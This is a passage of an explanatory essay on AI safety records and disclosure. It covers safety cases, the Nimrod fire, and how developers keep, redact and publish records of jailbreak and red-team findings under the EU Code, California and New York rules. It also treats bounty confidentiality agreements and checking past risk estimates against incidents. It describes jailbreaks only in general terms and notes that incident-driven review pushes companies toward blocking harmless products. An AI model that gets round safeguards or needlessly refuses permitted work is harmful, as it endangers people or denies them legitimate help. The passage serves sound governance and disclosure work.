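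Writing the claims down also shows how doubts add up. If the invented grocer is 95% sure of each of its three claims, the chance that all three are true could be as low as 85%, because each has a 5% chance of being false:

1 − (0.05 + 0.05 + 0.05) = 0.85

By this calculation, an argument that depends on 20 such claims would guarantee nothing, so a long safety case can look thorough and still be weak.

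Safety cases can also become a formality. In 2006 a British Nimrod, a military patrol aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan and exploded, killing all 14 people on board. The aircraft had a safety case, but Charles Haddon-Cave's official report, *The Nimrod Review* (2009), found that the safety case was full of errors and that the people who prepared it had assumed from the start that the aircraft was safe.

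An AI developer could make the same mistake by writing the argument first and then choosing test results that support it. A simple check is to look for each accepted failure in the safety case. If a severe failure is missing, its writers need to explain why it doesn't matter. Someone who didn't write the argument should do the checking.

### What to publish and what to hold back

A reviewer needs the exact attack to reproduce a failure, but publishing it would let anyone else reproduce it too. This is a strong reason to restrict the reproduction field, and sometimes the details of the safeguards, but a much weaker reason to withhold the rest of the record. An attacker learns little from the number of attempts, the harm rating, the decision or its expiry date. The invented grocer's allergen finding contains no attack to keep secret, and publishing it would help customers who might otherwise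 trust the assistant.

A developer can keep one full record and prepare shorter versions from it. The EU Code works roughly this way. The AI Office receives the Model Report with only the redactions that national security laws require, while the public gets a summary only where one is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. The summary may omit sensitive commercial information and anything that would weaken the developer's safeguards. California and New York also allow redactions, but the developer must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it safely can, and keep the original for five years. Describing redactions is useful for any company, because a reader who knows that something is missing can ask someone with access to check it.

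Confidentiality agreements can easily stay in force after the danger has passed. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, OpenAI and Anthropic require such agreements from outsiders in the programs that pay for jailbreaks related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic's agreement covers even jailbreaks that it has already fixed. Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose that researchers keep full prompts and harmful outputs secret, but be free to describe their work in general terms once the jailbreak is fixed or a set period has passed. Researchers should also be free to tell governments and other affected companies about the jailbreaks they find.

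Their proposal is modelled on software security, where researchers usually give a company a few months to repair a flaw before publishing it. The EU Code has a similar limit. If an independent evaluator with access to a model under the Code finds a problem, the developer can normally delay publication of the finding by no more than 30 business days. It can ask for longer in exceptional cases, such as when publication would materially increase a systemic risk.

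A publication deadline works less well for some AI failures than for ordinary software flaws. A jailbreak may work on several companies' models, so one company's fix doesn't make publication safe for the others. If people have downloaded a model's weights, the developer can't fix those copies, and the attack may remain dangerous for years. In those cases, the developer should still publish that the failure exists and how serious it is, and give the full details to the other affected companies and to an independent reviewer who can check the severity rating.

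### Checking old decisions against later incidents

Records also let a company check how well its reviewers judge failures. After each incident or near miss, someone should look for an earlier record of the same failure. If reviewers accepted the failure, the entries in the record can show whether they underestimated the harm, relied on a safeguard that failed, or made a sensible decision and were unlucky. If there is no record, the tests or the judge missed the failure, and stricter decisions about known failures would not have prevented the incident.

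One incident shows little about how accurate a company's estimates are, but the number of incidents across many accepted failures can show a lot. Suppose a company accepts 20 unrelated failures, and each record gives a 5% chance of an incident within a year. The company should expect about one incident. If there are four, the estimates are probably too low, because four or more incidents would happen only about 1.6% of the time if the estimates were accurate. The company should then raise its other estimates and review the acceptances that relied on them. The EU Code allows for this correction, because its safety margin can take into account how accurate similar assessments have been.

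The record works only if nobody rewrites old entries. After an accident, people tend to remember it as more predictable than it was, and a reviewer may be tempted to make an old estimate look more cautious. New information should go in a separate, dated entry, with the original left unchanged.

Good records also save time when the company has to report an incident. If a model contributes to someone's death, the EU Code gives the developer 10 days from learning of the model's involvement to submit an initial report. A final report, with an analysis of the cause and any failed safeguards, is due within 60 days of resolving the incident. California allows 15 days for most critical safety incidents, and New York will allow 72 hours. A developer that has to reconstruct which version was running and who approved it will struggle to meet the shorter deadlines.

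A company that accepts a dangerous failure may learn of its mistake when someone gets hurt, but if it blocks a harmless product, no incident will show that the decision was wrong. A company that learns only from incidents will therefore tend to become stricter, whether or not it needs to. To correct for this, it can also review a sample of its blocks and restrictions when they expire, and test whether the product would now be safe without them.
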